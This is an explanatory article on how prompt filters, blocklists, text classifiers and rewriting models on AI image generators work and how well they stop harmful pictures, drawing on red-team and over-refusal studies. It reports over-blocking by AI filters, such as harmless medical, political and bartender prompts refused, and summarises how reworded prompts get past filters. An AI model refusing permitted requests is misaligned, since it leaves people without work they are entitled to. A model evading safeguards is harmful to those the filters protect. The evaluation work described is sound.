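# How well prompt filters and topic blocklists on image generators stop harmful images

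## What a content filter on an image generator does

An AI image generator makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Most people use a model that runs on a company's computers, through a website, an app or a programming interface. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion pictures a week with that company's tools alone. No staff could look at them all, so companies rely on automatic checks.

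An image generator can have two kinds of content filter. A prompt filter checks the request before the service makes a picture, and an image filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Both compare what they receive with a category list, which is the set of topics the company's rules forbid, such as sexual content and graphic violence.

### From prompt to picture

*Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025), a study of OpenAI's older DALL·E generators, describes the usual design of an image generation service and where a company can place filters in it. A prompt filter checks each prompt when it arrives. The simplest kind is a blocklist, which refuses any prompt containing a listed word; other kinds use a trained model. If the filter refuses the prompt, the user gets an error message instead of a picture.

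A language model may then rewrite a prompt that passes, mainly because image models make better pictures from longer descriptions. Rewriting also works as a safeguard, since the language model can decline the request or soften the wording so that the picture is milder than the user asked for.

For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned news headlines about eight American politicians into 400 prompts and sent them all to three hosted services every week for 18 weeks. OpenAI refused 17% of the 7,200 requests. It also rewrote the prompts it accepted. Every original prompt named a politician, but only about 1% of the rewritten ones did. Someone who asked for a particular senator at a podium would get an anonymous man at a podium instead of a refusal. Stability AI refused 15% and showed no sign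 of removing names. StarryAI, a smaller service aimed at artists, didn't refuse or rewrite any prompts.

Next, a program called an encoder converts the text into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for prompts with similar meanings. An image model, which has learned from a vast collection of captioned pictures, turns those numbers into an image. Some image models (diffusion models) start from random noise and remove it step by step, using the numbers to guide each step. Others (autoregressive models) build the picture piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before. The difference hardly matters for filtering. With either kind, the picture can contain things the prompt never mentioned, because the model fills in whatever usually went with such words in its training pictures. A check on the prompt can't catch these additions, which is one reason for a second check at the end.

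OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), which covers that generator's safeguards and tests, describes each stage of a recent filter. A language model first checks the request against company policy. A second model, which can process both text and pictures, then checks everything that goes into the generator, including any photograph the user uploads for editing. The service also analyses the photograph and the prompt together, because an ordinary portrait and an ordinary-sounding instruction can combine into a malicious edit. Finally, the second model checks the finished picture. A violation at any of these points stops the process.

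### Hosted services and downloadable models

These filters depend on the company controlling the computers that run the model. Some developers instead publish the model's files, which anyone with a good enough graphics card can download and use to make pictures at home. Stable Diffusion, the best-known example, came with its own image filter, but Villa and colleagues cite earlier research showing that it mainly stopped sexual content and often let violent, disturbing and political pictures through.

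The filter on a downloaded model is separate software on the user's own machine, and the user can remove it, so how narrow it is matters little. Nobody else sees the prompt or the picture. The only restraint in the model files themselves is whatever the developer did during training, such as leaving explicit pictures out of the training data.

A filter is therefore part of a service, not part of the model. On StarryAI, for example, Greene and colleagues tested a modified version of Stable Diffusion XL, an openly published model, which the service ran without a visible filter. Another company could run the same model behind a strict filter. Refusal rates describe what a particular hosted service did in a particular period, and they don't measure what a determined person can make at home.

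### From written rules to something a machine can apply

A company's category list starts as a usage policy written in ordinary prose, and these policies differ between companies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, compared the policies of four generators in early 2024. All four companies prohibited "misleading" content. OpenAI, Midjourney and Microsoft also prohibited pictures meant to influence elections. Only OpenAI prohibited pictures of politicians.

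The differences remained in October 2025, when Columbia Journalism Review published a test by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre. The centre prompted six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, allowed anything. OpenAI's video app Sora was highly restricted, while the company's image generator in ChatGPT allowed about half of the figures.

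Policies also change. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (March 2025), OpenAI's head of model behavior described a shift from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" toward preventing real-world harm.

From the policy the company draws up its categories. For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports test results under sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse and wrongdoing, plus a leftover category that includes religious figures and fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. Engineers then have to put each category into a form that a machine can apply:

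- Words. Someone writes down terms or names, and software searches each prompt for them.
- Training labels. People mark many sample prompts or pictures as inside or outside a category, and a model learns to sort new ones the same way.
- Instructions. The company writes out the rule for a language model, which compares each request with it.

Each conversion loses something. A word list drops all context. Labels preserve only the distinctions present in the samples. Written instructions keep the most, but even a very capable language model can use only the request, the picture and perhaps the surrounding conversation, and many rules depend on something else. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, a rule about purpose and quantity. A poster looks the same whether a supporter wants one copy for home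 or a campaign plans to send out ten thousand.

"Misleading" has the same problem. A realistic picture of a flooded street is harmless until someone posts it as tonight's news. The caption then makes it a fabrication, a picture presented as evidence of something that did not happen, but the caption is added after the filter has run.

### Five measures

Research on these filters repeatedly uses five measures that are easy to confuse. To see how they differ, suppose a service receives 1,000 prompts in a day, 100 of them harmful.

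| Kind of prompt | Number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, listed topic, asked for plainly | 40 | 38 |
| Harmful, listed topic, reworded to get past the filter | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful, no listed topic | 40 | 0 |
| Harmless | 900 | 27 |

Suppose also that, of the ten reworded prompts that get through, eight produce the forbidden picture and two produce something innocuous.

**Block rate** is the share of a given set of prompts that the system refuses. Here it is 75 out of 1,000, or 7.5%, but for the 40 plain requests on listed topics it is 95%. A block rate means very little unless you know which prompts were tested. For instance, Greene and colleagues recorded a 17% block rate at OpenAI using prompts based on news headlines. Many of those prompts were innocent, so a higher rate would not necessarily have been better.

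**Bypass rate** is the share of prompts written to get past a filter that produce the forbidden picture. If 8 out of 20 such prompts produce it, the bypass rate is 40%. The rate can be low for reasons unrelated to the filter. In the 2024 tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the generator DreamStudio rarely refused anything, yet it produced convincing false pictures in only 35% of test runs because many of its pictures had obvious errors. A better image model behind the same filter would have had a higher bypass rate.

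**Recall** is the share of requests inside the listed categories that the filter catches: 48 out of 60, or 80%.

**Coverage** is the share of harmful requests that fall inside any listed category: 60 out of 100, or 60%.

**Over-blocking** is the refusal of harmless requests: 27 out of 900, or 3%.

Recall and coverage multiply. If the filter refuses no unlisted harm by luck, then

share of harmful requests stopped = coverage × recall = 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48.

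Perfect recall would raise this to 60% and no further. The rest would require a longer list.

Published figures often use other denominators. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) defines recall over finished pictures instead of requests. OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader marked 685 of them as violations. The prompt check would have caught 77.2% of the 685, the image check 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. The 27 pictures that both checks would have missed make up 3.9% of the violations or 0.9% of everything generated, and a report could accurately cite either figure.

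The same document also covers a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about a request before drawing. OpenAI has trained it to steer bad requests toward safe pictures. In this mode, 6.7% of pictures broke the rules, against 22.0% in the standard mode. Combined recall was lower, at 87.5%, perhaps because the remaining violations were harder to spot. But the share of safe results was slightly higher (99.2% against 99.1%), so choosing a mode by recall alone would mean choosing the slightly less safe one.

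A stricter filter can also block many more permitted requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports results from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat the safeguards. With checks on the prompt and the picture only, the system avoided forbidden output in 95.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse requests, the system avoided forbidden output in 97.1% of cases, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. These were hard cases by design, so ordinary users would presumably have met fewer wrongful refusals.

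### What "effective" can mean

When a company calls its filter effective, it could be answering any of three questions:

- Does the filter stop a listed topic when someone asks for it plainly?
- Does it stop a listed topic when someone rewords the request?
- Is the harm on the list at all?

In the invented example, the filter refuses 95% of the plain requests, 50% of the reworded ones and none of the unlisted ones. More training data or a stronger model might raise the first two figures, but neither would raise the third much, because even a filter that applies its list perfectly allows whatever the list omits.

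The Center for Countering Digital Hate tried 40 prompts on each of four image generators. Half sought compromising pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and half sought pictures that could serve as false evidence of election fraud or voter intimidation. The researchers tried plain wording first and then reworded versions, and they counted a failure if either produced a realistic, misleading picture. ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator blocked every candidate picture but produced misleading pictures in 55% and 75% of the voting tests, respectively.

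A blocklist can easily include a candidate's name, but a prompt for a scene of ballots or polling places doesn't need one. The Center judged that the resulting pictures "did not appear to violate" the companies' policies, which is hard to reconcile with its own comparison showing that those policies prohibited misleading content. The most likely explanation is that the written rules were broader than the list the filters applied. Image Creator is the clearer example of the two, because ChatGPT Plus produced no realistic picture from any plain prompt and failed only after prompts were reworded.

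Those systems are long out of date, but newer ones have the same problem. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026), an analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, repeated a set of disinformation tests from the previous spring on six generators and found that only one company had made real safety improvements.

Published test results can differ widely. In OpenAI's own tests of the main version of Images 2.5, 1.09% of prompts designed to break the rules led to a forbidden picture reaching the user, and for political content the figure was 0.35%. The next month, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator made pictures conveying false claims about US midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard,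 which rates the reliability of news sources, used its own prompts and counted pictures that conveyed a false claim, while OpenAI counted pictures that broke its policy. A picture could therefore count as a failure in one test but not in the other. It is hard to tell how much of the gap this explains, because OpenAI's categories include fabricated depictions of real people, and some of NewsGuard's pictures may also have broken OpenAI's rules.

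## Blocklists of words and names

A blocklist filter works in four steps:

1. Normalise the text. The software converts capitals to lower case, strips accents and stray punctuation and removes extra spaces, so that "KNIFE" and "Knife," both become "knife".
2. Split the text into words. For entries such as "ski mask" or a person's full name, the software also collects each run of two or three neighbouring words.
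3. Compare every word and run with the list.
4. Refuse the prompt if anything matches. Otherwise, pass it to the next stage.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because someone has to decide what counts as a match.

### Exact, partial and approximate matching

Exact matching blocks a word only if it is identical to an entry on the list. It is the easiest method to predict and also the fastest, since the software can look a word up directly however long the list is. An entry for "gun" blocks only "gun", so the list needs separate entries for "guns", "handgun" and "gunfire". Exact matching also misses words with typing errors.

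Partial matching looks for an entry's letters anywhere in the prompt, even inside a longer word. The entry "gun" covers "guns", "handgun" and "gunfire", but it also covers "burgundy". Short entries cause the most false matches. One research list includes "ants" and "pus" as signs of a disturbing picture, and partial matching would then block any prompt containing "elephants", "restaurants" or "octopus".

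Approximate matching blocks words that differ slightly from a blocklist entry. The usual measure is edit distance, the number of letters you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another. With a limit of one, the filter catches many misspellings. But "blood" is also one letter away from "flood" and "bloom", and "gun" is one letter away from "sun". Long words have fewer near matches, so it makes sense to allow errors only in long entries. The method is also slower, because a direct look-up no longer works.

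It can be hard to tell from outside which method a company uses. When Microsoft blocked the phrase "pro choice" in its image generator in 2024, the misspelling "pro choce" stopped working too, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images*. Microsoft may have used approximate matching, or it may have added the misspelling to the list.

### A worked case: T2I-RiskyPrompt

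Companies rarely publish their blocklists, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built one in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* and tested it against other filters. They first drew up 14 risk categories from the policies of seven companies and image generators. "Risky" is broader than "harmful" here, since it includes any picture of a political leader.

They then collected 12,251 prompts. The prompts on pornography, violence and disturbing content came from earlier research collections. For copyright, the team showed OpenAI's GPT-4o pictures of Disney and Pokémon characters and company logos, and had it write prompts to match. For crime, GPT-4o listed objects and settings associated with each offence and combined them at random.

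The team also had GPT-4o rewrite each prompt to make it clearer and emphasise its category. GPT-4o refused the pornographic prompts, so the team trained another model for those. They then removed near-duplicates, had GPT-4o assign each prompt to one or more categories and checked the labels by hand. Finally, they made pictures from every prompt with two image models and discarded the prompts whose pictures lacked the intended content, which left 6,432 prompts.

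Existing word lists covered too few of the categories, so the team made new ones. GPT-4o picked out the words in each prompt that best indicated its category, and for most categories the team kept the 20 or so most frequent, such as 20 for weapons and conflict. In the blood and drug categories, a single keyword was enough to catch about 90% of the prompts. Blocking one politician's name doesn't catch prompts that name another, so for categories based on names the team listed every name that appeared in the prompts. These lists have 202 entries for political figures, 198 for cartoon characters and 440 for logos.

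Zhang and colleagues first measured the lists' recall. Then they added each filter in turn to Stable Diffusion 1.4, made two pictures per prompt and counted the prompts that still produced at least one risky picture. Besides the lists, the filters included a text classifier, trained to look for sexual and other offensive content in the prompt, and two image filters. The first image filter mainly detects pornography, and the second, Q16, looks for a wider range of offensive pictures.

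| Category | Caught by word lists (%) | Still risky: no filter (%) | Word lists (%) | Text classifier (%) | Pornography image filter (%) | Q16 image filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.9 | 97.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 17.2 | 83.4 |
| Borderline pornography | 98.5 | 92.3 | 1.1 | 7.3 | 10.9 | 83.7 |
| Weapons and conflict | 89.4 | 84.6 | 22.2 | 11.0 | 81.6 | 36.5 |
| Blood | 98.2 | 67.6 | 11.6 | 26.1 | 67.0 | 18.0 |
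| Terrifying content | 89.2 | 85.2 | 22.1 | 27.6 | 83.7 | 25.0 |
| Other disturbing content | 79.4 | 78.9 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 78.9 | 36.9 |
| Drugs | 99.4 | 74.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 72.6 | 24.7 |
| Illegal trade | 97.7 | 52.6 | 1.9 | 23.9 | 48.8 | 46.5 |
| Theft and robbery | 92.4 | 72.7 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 68.2 | 26.3 |
| Other illegal content | 69.2 | 64.1 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 62.8 | 46.3 |
| Logos | 100.0 | 73.7 | 2.3 | 62.7 | 73.7 | 72.0 |
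| Cartoon characters | 100.0 | 82.6 | 3.0 | 58.8 | 82.3 | 79.0 |
| Political figures | 99.8 | 91.4 | 17.8 | 30.7 | 91.2 | 75.7 |
| Political metaphor | 90.3 | 88.6 | 18.9 | 17.0 | 88.3 | 59.5 |
| Average | 92.9 | 79.0 | 11.9 | 24.7 | 66.2 | 51.0 |

On average, the word lists did much better than any other single filter. (The paper prints an average of 17.0% for the text classifier, but its 14 results average 24.7%.) The lists' biggest advantage was on logos and cartoon characters, because they can include names like Winnie the Pooh that a classifier trained on offensive language has no basis for flagging. The pornography filter made almost no difference on other kinds of images. Q16 was weak on pornography but far better on blood and horror. With all four filters together, 8.9% of prompts still produced a risky picture.

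These results make the word lists look more effective than they are, because the team took the words from the same prompts it used for the test, after GPT-4o had made each prompt's category more obvious. The test therefore measures how well a list catches plain requests on listed topics under nearly ideal conditions.

The two sets of results also conflict. If the lists caught 99.8% of the prompts about political figures, at most 0.2% could still produce a picture, but 17.8% did in the second test. Nine of the 14 categories have this conflict, so the two tests must have used different lists, matching rules or prompts.

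A bigger gap is that the team didn't run the lists on harmless prompts, so a filter that refused everything would have had a perfect score. The lists include "store", "bag", "power", "smoke" and "Anna" (from *Frozen*), so a request for a girl named Anna leaving a store with a bag would match three entries in three categories.

### Words without context, pictures without the usual words

The same word can be harmless in one prompt and harmful in another, so no choice of blocklist entries can fully separate the two. "Knife", for example, appears in requests for cookbook illustrations as well as for stabbings. Blocking the word stops the cookbook requests too, while allowing it lets some violent requests through. A longer entry, such as a phrase that describes an attack, blocks fewer harmless requests but misses more violent ones.

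Trained filters can make similar mistakes. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which rates AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a game map for an escape from a mental hospital. The reason for the refusal isn't public, and OpenAI's filter is more than a word list. But a word list containing "mental hospital" would also have blocked the request.

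A blocklist can also miss a prompt that describes a banned subject without using the usual words for it. For *Modal Aphasia* (2025), researchers trained several models to refuse requests for pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic. The models refused most prompts that contained the word "feet", but when the prompt used a rare expression for feet instead, only one of the models ever refused. These models had learned to refuse from examples rather than from a blocklist, but a blocklist would do no better unless it included that expression. A developer who doesn't know the expression can't list it or test for it.

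Sometimes users aren't trying to get past the filter. The best-known evidence comes from Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. They searched Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures, using 26 keywords and phrases on seven themes, including hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. They then collected the prompts users had written for those pictures and removed duplicates, which left 4,703 prompts, known as I2P (inappropriate image prompts).

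An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of these prompts as toxic. Schramowski and colleagues then made ten pictures from each prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and image classifiers marked 39% of the pictures as inappropriate. The share ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images. They concluded that suppressing "bad" words isn't a reliable way to prevent such pictures.

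The evidence is weaker than the contrast between 1.5% and 39% suggests. The classifiers were cautious and wrongly flagged perhaps 9% of acceptable pictures, so the true figure was probably nearer a third than 39%. Toxicity scorers are also designed to find rude and insulting language, so they can miss a politely worded request for a bleeding corpse that a blocklist containing "corpse" would catch. I2P does show that a list of offensive words isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues ran 3,270 of its prompts on eight models and found that 22% to 57% of the pictures were risky, depending on the model, so the problem wasn't limited to one early model.

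In another experiment, Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion very short prompts about the bodies of people from 50 countries, with no sexual wording, and made 100 pictures for each country. On average, 35% of the pictures showed explicit nudity, and for Japan the figure was over 75%. The model had learned to associate country names with nudity from its training pictures, and no sensible blocklist would include the names of countries.

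Thalen reports in *Midjourney wants people to flag inappropriate AI art* that the researcher Tim Boucher got many nude pictures from version 6 of Midjourney, a commercial service, with ordinary requests, such as for photographs of a beach party.

### Harmless requests refused

Companies sometimes respond to harmful images by banning the words that led to them. In early 2023, Midjourney refused prompts containing "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "cervix" and other terms for the reproductive system. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes the ban as a temporary measure against shocking or gory pictures. Midjourney also locked some users out for a time after they used a banned word.

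Midjourney's blocklist drew odd distinctions between medical words. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) reported that it allowed "liver", "kidney" and "stethoscope" but blocked "speculum", the name of a basic gynaecological instrument. The ban also stopped a woman who wanted a picture of a placenta as a gift for a friend who studied the organ. The list responded to a real problem, because Midjourney tended to turn gynaecological subjects into nude or gory pictures, but it only hid this fault in the image model.

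Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that restricting prompts was the cheapest and quickest fix, and that it produced "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said the company was testing a replacement that wouldn't rely on banned words.

Microsoft did much the same in March 2024, after one of its engineers complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, about violent and sexual images from the company's image generator. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), Microsoft blocked the terms "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. Students making a poster for either side of the abortion debate could no longer name their position in a prompt. The generator still produced images of violent car crashes.

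More recent research measures over-blocking in systems that use trained models alongside or instead of word lists. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write harmless prompts that look risky, such as a Minecraft tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks. They also made a harmful counterpart for each prompt in a smaller test set and ran both sets on five systems.

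| System | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7 | 76.3 |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.9 | 54.6 |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1 | 48.6 |
| DALL·E 3, programming interface | 18.5 | 57.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Ordinary users would have met far fewer refusals, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another AI model often refused. Human checks found that more than 92% of the "harmless" prompts were harmless, so a few may not have been. Comparing the two columns is more informative. Systems that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too, although DALL·E 3, used through its programming interface, did much better than Imagen 3 or FLUX.

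Two systems refused harmless prompts about illegal activities more often than harmful ones. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones, and FLUX refused 72.5% and 58.4%. In one case, a system refused a prompt for a video-game scene about heroin smuggling but accepted one for a realistic scene of the same crime.

Wording seems to explain part of this. When Cheng and colleagues had a language model reword the harmless prompts about illegal activities, refusals by DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%. But only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning, so many of the accepted prompts were different requests.

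The newest figures come from *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of which stereotypes image models draw when a prompt doesn't specify them. The researchers wrote 1,831 neutral prompts and requested three pictures for each. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the requests. The rate was 44.0% for prompts on race, 29.9% for religion and 19.0% for professions. The prompts it refused every time included one about a bartender who had just taken an order. GPT Image 2 returned no picture for only 0.3% of the requests.

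Some of the missing pictures may not have been safety refusals, because some prompts were vague, such as those about a people's social outlook, and the chat version of Nano Banana 2 sometimes answered with text. But GPT Image 2 drew nearly all of the same prompts, so vagueness can't fully explain the missing pictures. Dai and colleagues suspect that combining a word for a group of people with a request to describe them triggered the refusals.

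### Why most refusals can be wrong

When harmful prompts are rare, even a filter that seldom makes mistakes can be wrong in most of its refusals. If a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block 900 harmful prompts and 9,990 harmless ones. About 92% of its refusals would be mistakes.

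| | Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 refusals are correct, or about 8%. In general, if p is the share of prompts that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of harmless prompts that it blocks, then

share of refusals that are correct = (c × p) / (c × p + f × (1 − p)).

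Catching more harmful prompts would barely raise the share of correct refusals, which would reach only 9% even if the filter caught all 1,000. Reducing errors on harmless prompts would help much more, but the filter would have to wrongly block fewer than one harmless prompt in 1,000 before even half of its refusals were correct. The share also depends on how often the service's users send harmful prompts. If 1% of prompts were harmful instead of 0.1%, about 48% of the same filter's refusals would be correct.

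A filter can be useful even when most of its refusals are mistakes. In the example it stops 900 harmful pictures and lets 99% of harmless requests through. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the 900 pictures are and how much a refusal affects the 9,990 people whose harmless requests it blocks. The effect is small if they only have to change a word, larger if the word is the subject of the picture, as with the placenta, and larger still if the company suspends people. A single refusal is weak evidence against a user, which makes Midjourney's temporary lockouts hard to justify. Microsoft's rule, which threatened suspension only after multiple violations, was more reasonable, although someone who works on a sensitive subject can easily collect several refusals.

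At the 4 billion pictures a week that OpenAI reports, an error rate of 1% would mean around 40 million wrongful refusals a week. The refusal rates from *OVERT* can't replace that 1%, because its prompts were far more likely than everyday ones to cause a refusal. Usually only the company can measure the rate for everyday prompts.

### The case for blocklists

Blocklists still have advantages. Looking up a few dozen words takes almost no computing, far less than having a language model read the prompt. A small company without a safety team can use a blocklist, and a large company can run one first so that the obvious cases never reach the filters that need more computing.

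Blocklists are predictable. The same prompt gets the same result until someone edits the list, and the refusal message can name the banned word. Midjourney's message named "abortion". OpenAI's DALL·E 2, in which Villa and colleagues inferred a blocklist, rejected a similar request with only a general reference to its content policy. A user who knows which word caused the refusal can change it or complain about it. An outside reviewer who had the list could also check it. The lists in T2I-RiskyPrompt have about 1,100 entries in total, which someone could read in half an hour.

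Developers can correct mistakes in a blocklist within minutes by adding or deleting entries, while a trained classifier may need new examples, retraining and another round of tests. Microsoft blocked several phrases soon after the complaint about its generator became public.

Blocklists work best on distinctive names. "Maleficent" has few innocent uses, so blocking it causes little over-blocking. When a name is also an ordinary word, listing a phrase instead can reduce over-blocking. Zhang and colleagues listed "Apple logo" instead of "Apple", which lets people request the fruit but misses requests that describe the logo in other words.

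A company can add a blocklist entry quickly, but only after someone has noticed the problem and only if the problem has a name. Midjourney could block pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2024 because a request for either man normally includes his name (Nover, *Midjourney quiets down politics*). But blocking the ordinary words for a polling place would also block honest pictures of elections.

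## Filters that judge meaning and finished pictures

A blocklist only matches words, so one that includes "knife" blocks a cookbook illustration of a knife as well as a stabbing. A filter that evaluates the whole sentence can often distinguish the two, and a filter that checks the finished picture doesn't depend on the wording.

### Text classifiers

A text classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely a prompt is to belong to a forbidden category. It works in three steps:

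1. An encoder converts the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. During training, software adjusts the weights until harmful examples get high scores and harmless ones get low scores.
3. The filter compares the score with a threshold and refuses the prompt if the score is higher.

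In the simplest kind of classifier,

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x is the prompt's vector, w is the list of weights, w·x is the sum from the second step and b is a constant. Suppose vectors had only three numbers and training had produced the weights 3, −1 and 2 and the constant −2. A prompt for a stabbing with the vector (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) would have a total of 1.3 and a score of 0.79. A prompt for a cookbook illustration with the vector (0.3, 0.8, 0.2) would have a total of −1.5 and a score of 0.18. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two, although both prompts contain "knife".

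Lowering the threshold catches more harmful prompts but also refuses more harmless ones. Where to set it is a business decision that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A company can use a very low threshold for sexual pictures of children and a higher one for cartoon violence.

OpenAI's moderation service, which developers can use to check text, scores each text on 11 categories of harm and flags it if a score reaches a threshold. Villa and colleagues ran the service on 3,402 prompts, all versions or translations of 42 requests from earlier research on harmful pictures. The service flagged 363 prompts. DALL·E 3 refused 1,652, including 344 of the flagged prompts. Because DALL·E 3 accepted the other 19 flagged prompts, they concluded that OpenAI wasn't using the service to reject prompts for DALL·E 3.

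Two filters from the same company gave very different results on the same prompts, perhaps partly because they covered different categories. DALL·E 3's instructions ruled out pictures of public figures, for example, while the moderation service checks for categories such as hate, violence and sexual content.

A classifier gives no reason for its score, so its mistakes are harder to diagnose than a blocklist's. It is also unreliable on prompts unlike anything in its training data, and its score for such a prompt can look as confident as any other.

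### Language models that apply written rules

A language model can check prompts without separate training for each category of banned content. The service gives the model the company's written rules and the user's request, perhaps with the earlier conversation, and asks whether the request breaks a rule. The model returns a verdict, sometimes after writing out its reasoning, and the service refuses or allows the request accordingly.

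Using a language model to judge prompts suits rules with exceptions. Suppose a company forbids pictures of open wounds except for medical teaching, and someone requests a diagram of a knife wound for a first-aid course. A text classifier might give the prompt a middling score because the prompt resembles both forbidden and permitted examples. A language model can apply the exception, although it can't check whether the course exists.

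OpenAI has moved towards this method. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, lists safety classifiers as the first check on a request. Five months later, the company described the first check for Images 2.5 as a language model that applies OpenAI's policies. OpenAI hasn't compared the two checks on the same prompts, so the effect of this change alone is unknown.

New rules are also easier to introduce. Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI tested whether the model could draw infographics that would help a novice make dangerous substances such as biological toxins. A bioweapons expert judged a few of the results accurate enough to help. OpenAI then wrote a version of its biological-risk policy for pictures and had a safety model apply it to everything entering and leaving the generator. The company tested the safety model on 772 pictures and said it was about as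 accurate as its text filters, but didn't publish the rates.

Language models are slower and more expensive than simple classifiers. According to OpenAI, the faster version of Images 2.6 can make a low-quality picture in as little as six seconds, so a two-second check would add a third to that wait. Language models also have a security weakness that simple classifiers don't. Villa and colleagues point out that a language model receives the company's instructions and the user's words as one text, with no firm separation between them.

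### Prompt rewriting

A service can also have a language model rewrite the prompt without the forbidden part. A request for a named politician in a bloody fistfight might become a description of two men in suits having a heated argument. The image model receives only the new description.

Prompt rewriting is now common. *AtelierEval* (2026), a study of how well people and language models write prompts, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao among the platforms that do it automatically. It found that rewriting reduced the difference in quality between skilled and unskilled users' results. But rewriting sometimes conflicted with detailed prompts that another language model had prepared, and the pictures then met fewer of the stated requirements. Rewriting can therefore worsen results even for harmless requests.

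Villa and colleagues measured how much DALL·E 3's rewriting softened harmful requests. They scored each prompt with OpenAI's moderation service before and after rewriting and treated the 11 scores as a vector. The vector's direction shows which kinds of harm the prompt involves, and its length shows how severe they are:

change in severity = (length after − length before) / length before × 100%.

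If a prompt scored 0.6 for violence, 0.8 for self-harm and zero for everything else, its vector of scores would have a length of 1. Halving both scores would reduce the length by 50% without changing the vector's direction.

Across the 33 English prompts that DALL·E 3 accepted, measured severity fell by an average of 64% and a median of 84%. One request for a photograph of a starving, injured child became a longer and more sympathetic description. Its measured severity fell by 98%, although the subject was much the same.

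These figures cover only the text, and a milder description can still produce a disturbing picture. Some of the rewritten prompts also weren't mild. Villa and colleagues took 100 of the rewritten prompts with the highest severity scores, all of which DALL·E 3 had accepted, and sent them to the older DALL·E 2, which refused 23.

A test that only counts refusals doesn't detect rewriting. A service that turns every violent request into a harmless picture has a block rate of 0%, the same as a service with no filter, so testers have to look at the pictures to tell the two apart. DALL·E 3's programming interface returned the rewritten prompt along with the picture, but ChatGPT didn't display it, so its users might not have known why a picture differed from their request.

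### From DALL·E 2 to DALL·E 3

OpenAI hadn't published the detailed design of the filters in DALL·E 2 or DALL·E 3, so Villa and colleagues inferred it from how the services behaved. They concluded that DALL·E 2 had a blocklist followed by a second filter, which may have compared the prompt's vector with those of forbidden subjects. DALL·E 3 instead used a language model that rewrote prompts and could reject them. It also had a text filter, which probably ran after the rewriting, and apparently an image filter at the end. The evidence that these stages existed is stronger than the evidence for how each one worked.

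The newer design didn't simply add to the older one. When Villa and colleagues sent the same 84 prompts to both generators, the results were:

| | DALL·E 2 accepted | DALL·E 2 refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 accepted | 47 | 8 |
| DALL·E 3 refused | 11 | 18 |

Of 84 prompts, DALL·E 3 refused 29 and DALL·E 2 refused 26, a difference too small to mean much. But their results differed on 19 prompts, so a company that replaces its filter can start allowing some requests it used to refuse, even if it refuses more requests overall.

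### Why a filter and an image model can disagree

A prompt filter is meant to predict what picture a prompt will produce, but it is usually separate from the model that generates the picture, and the two have learned different things about language.

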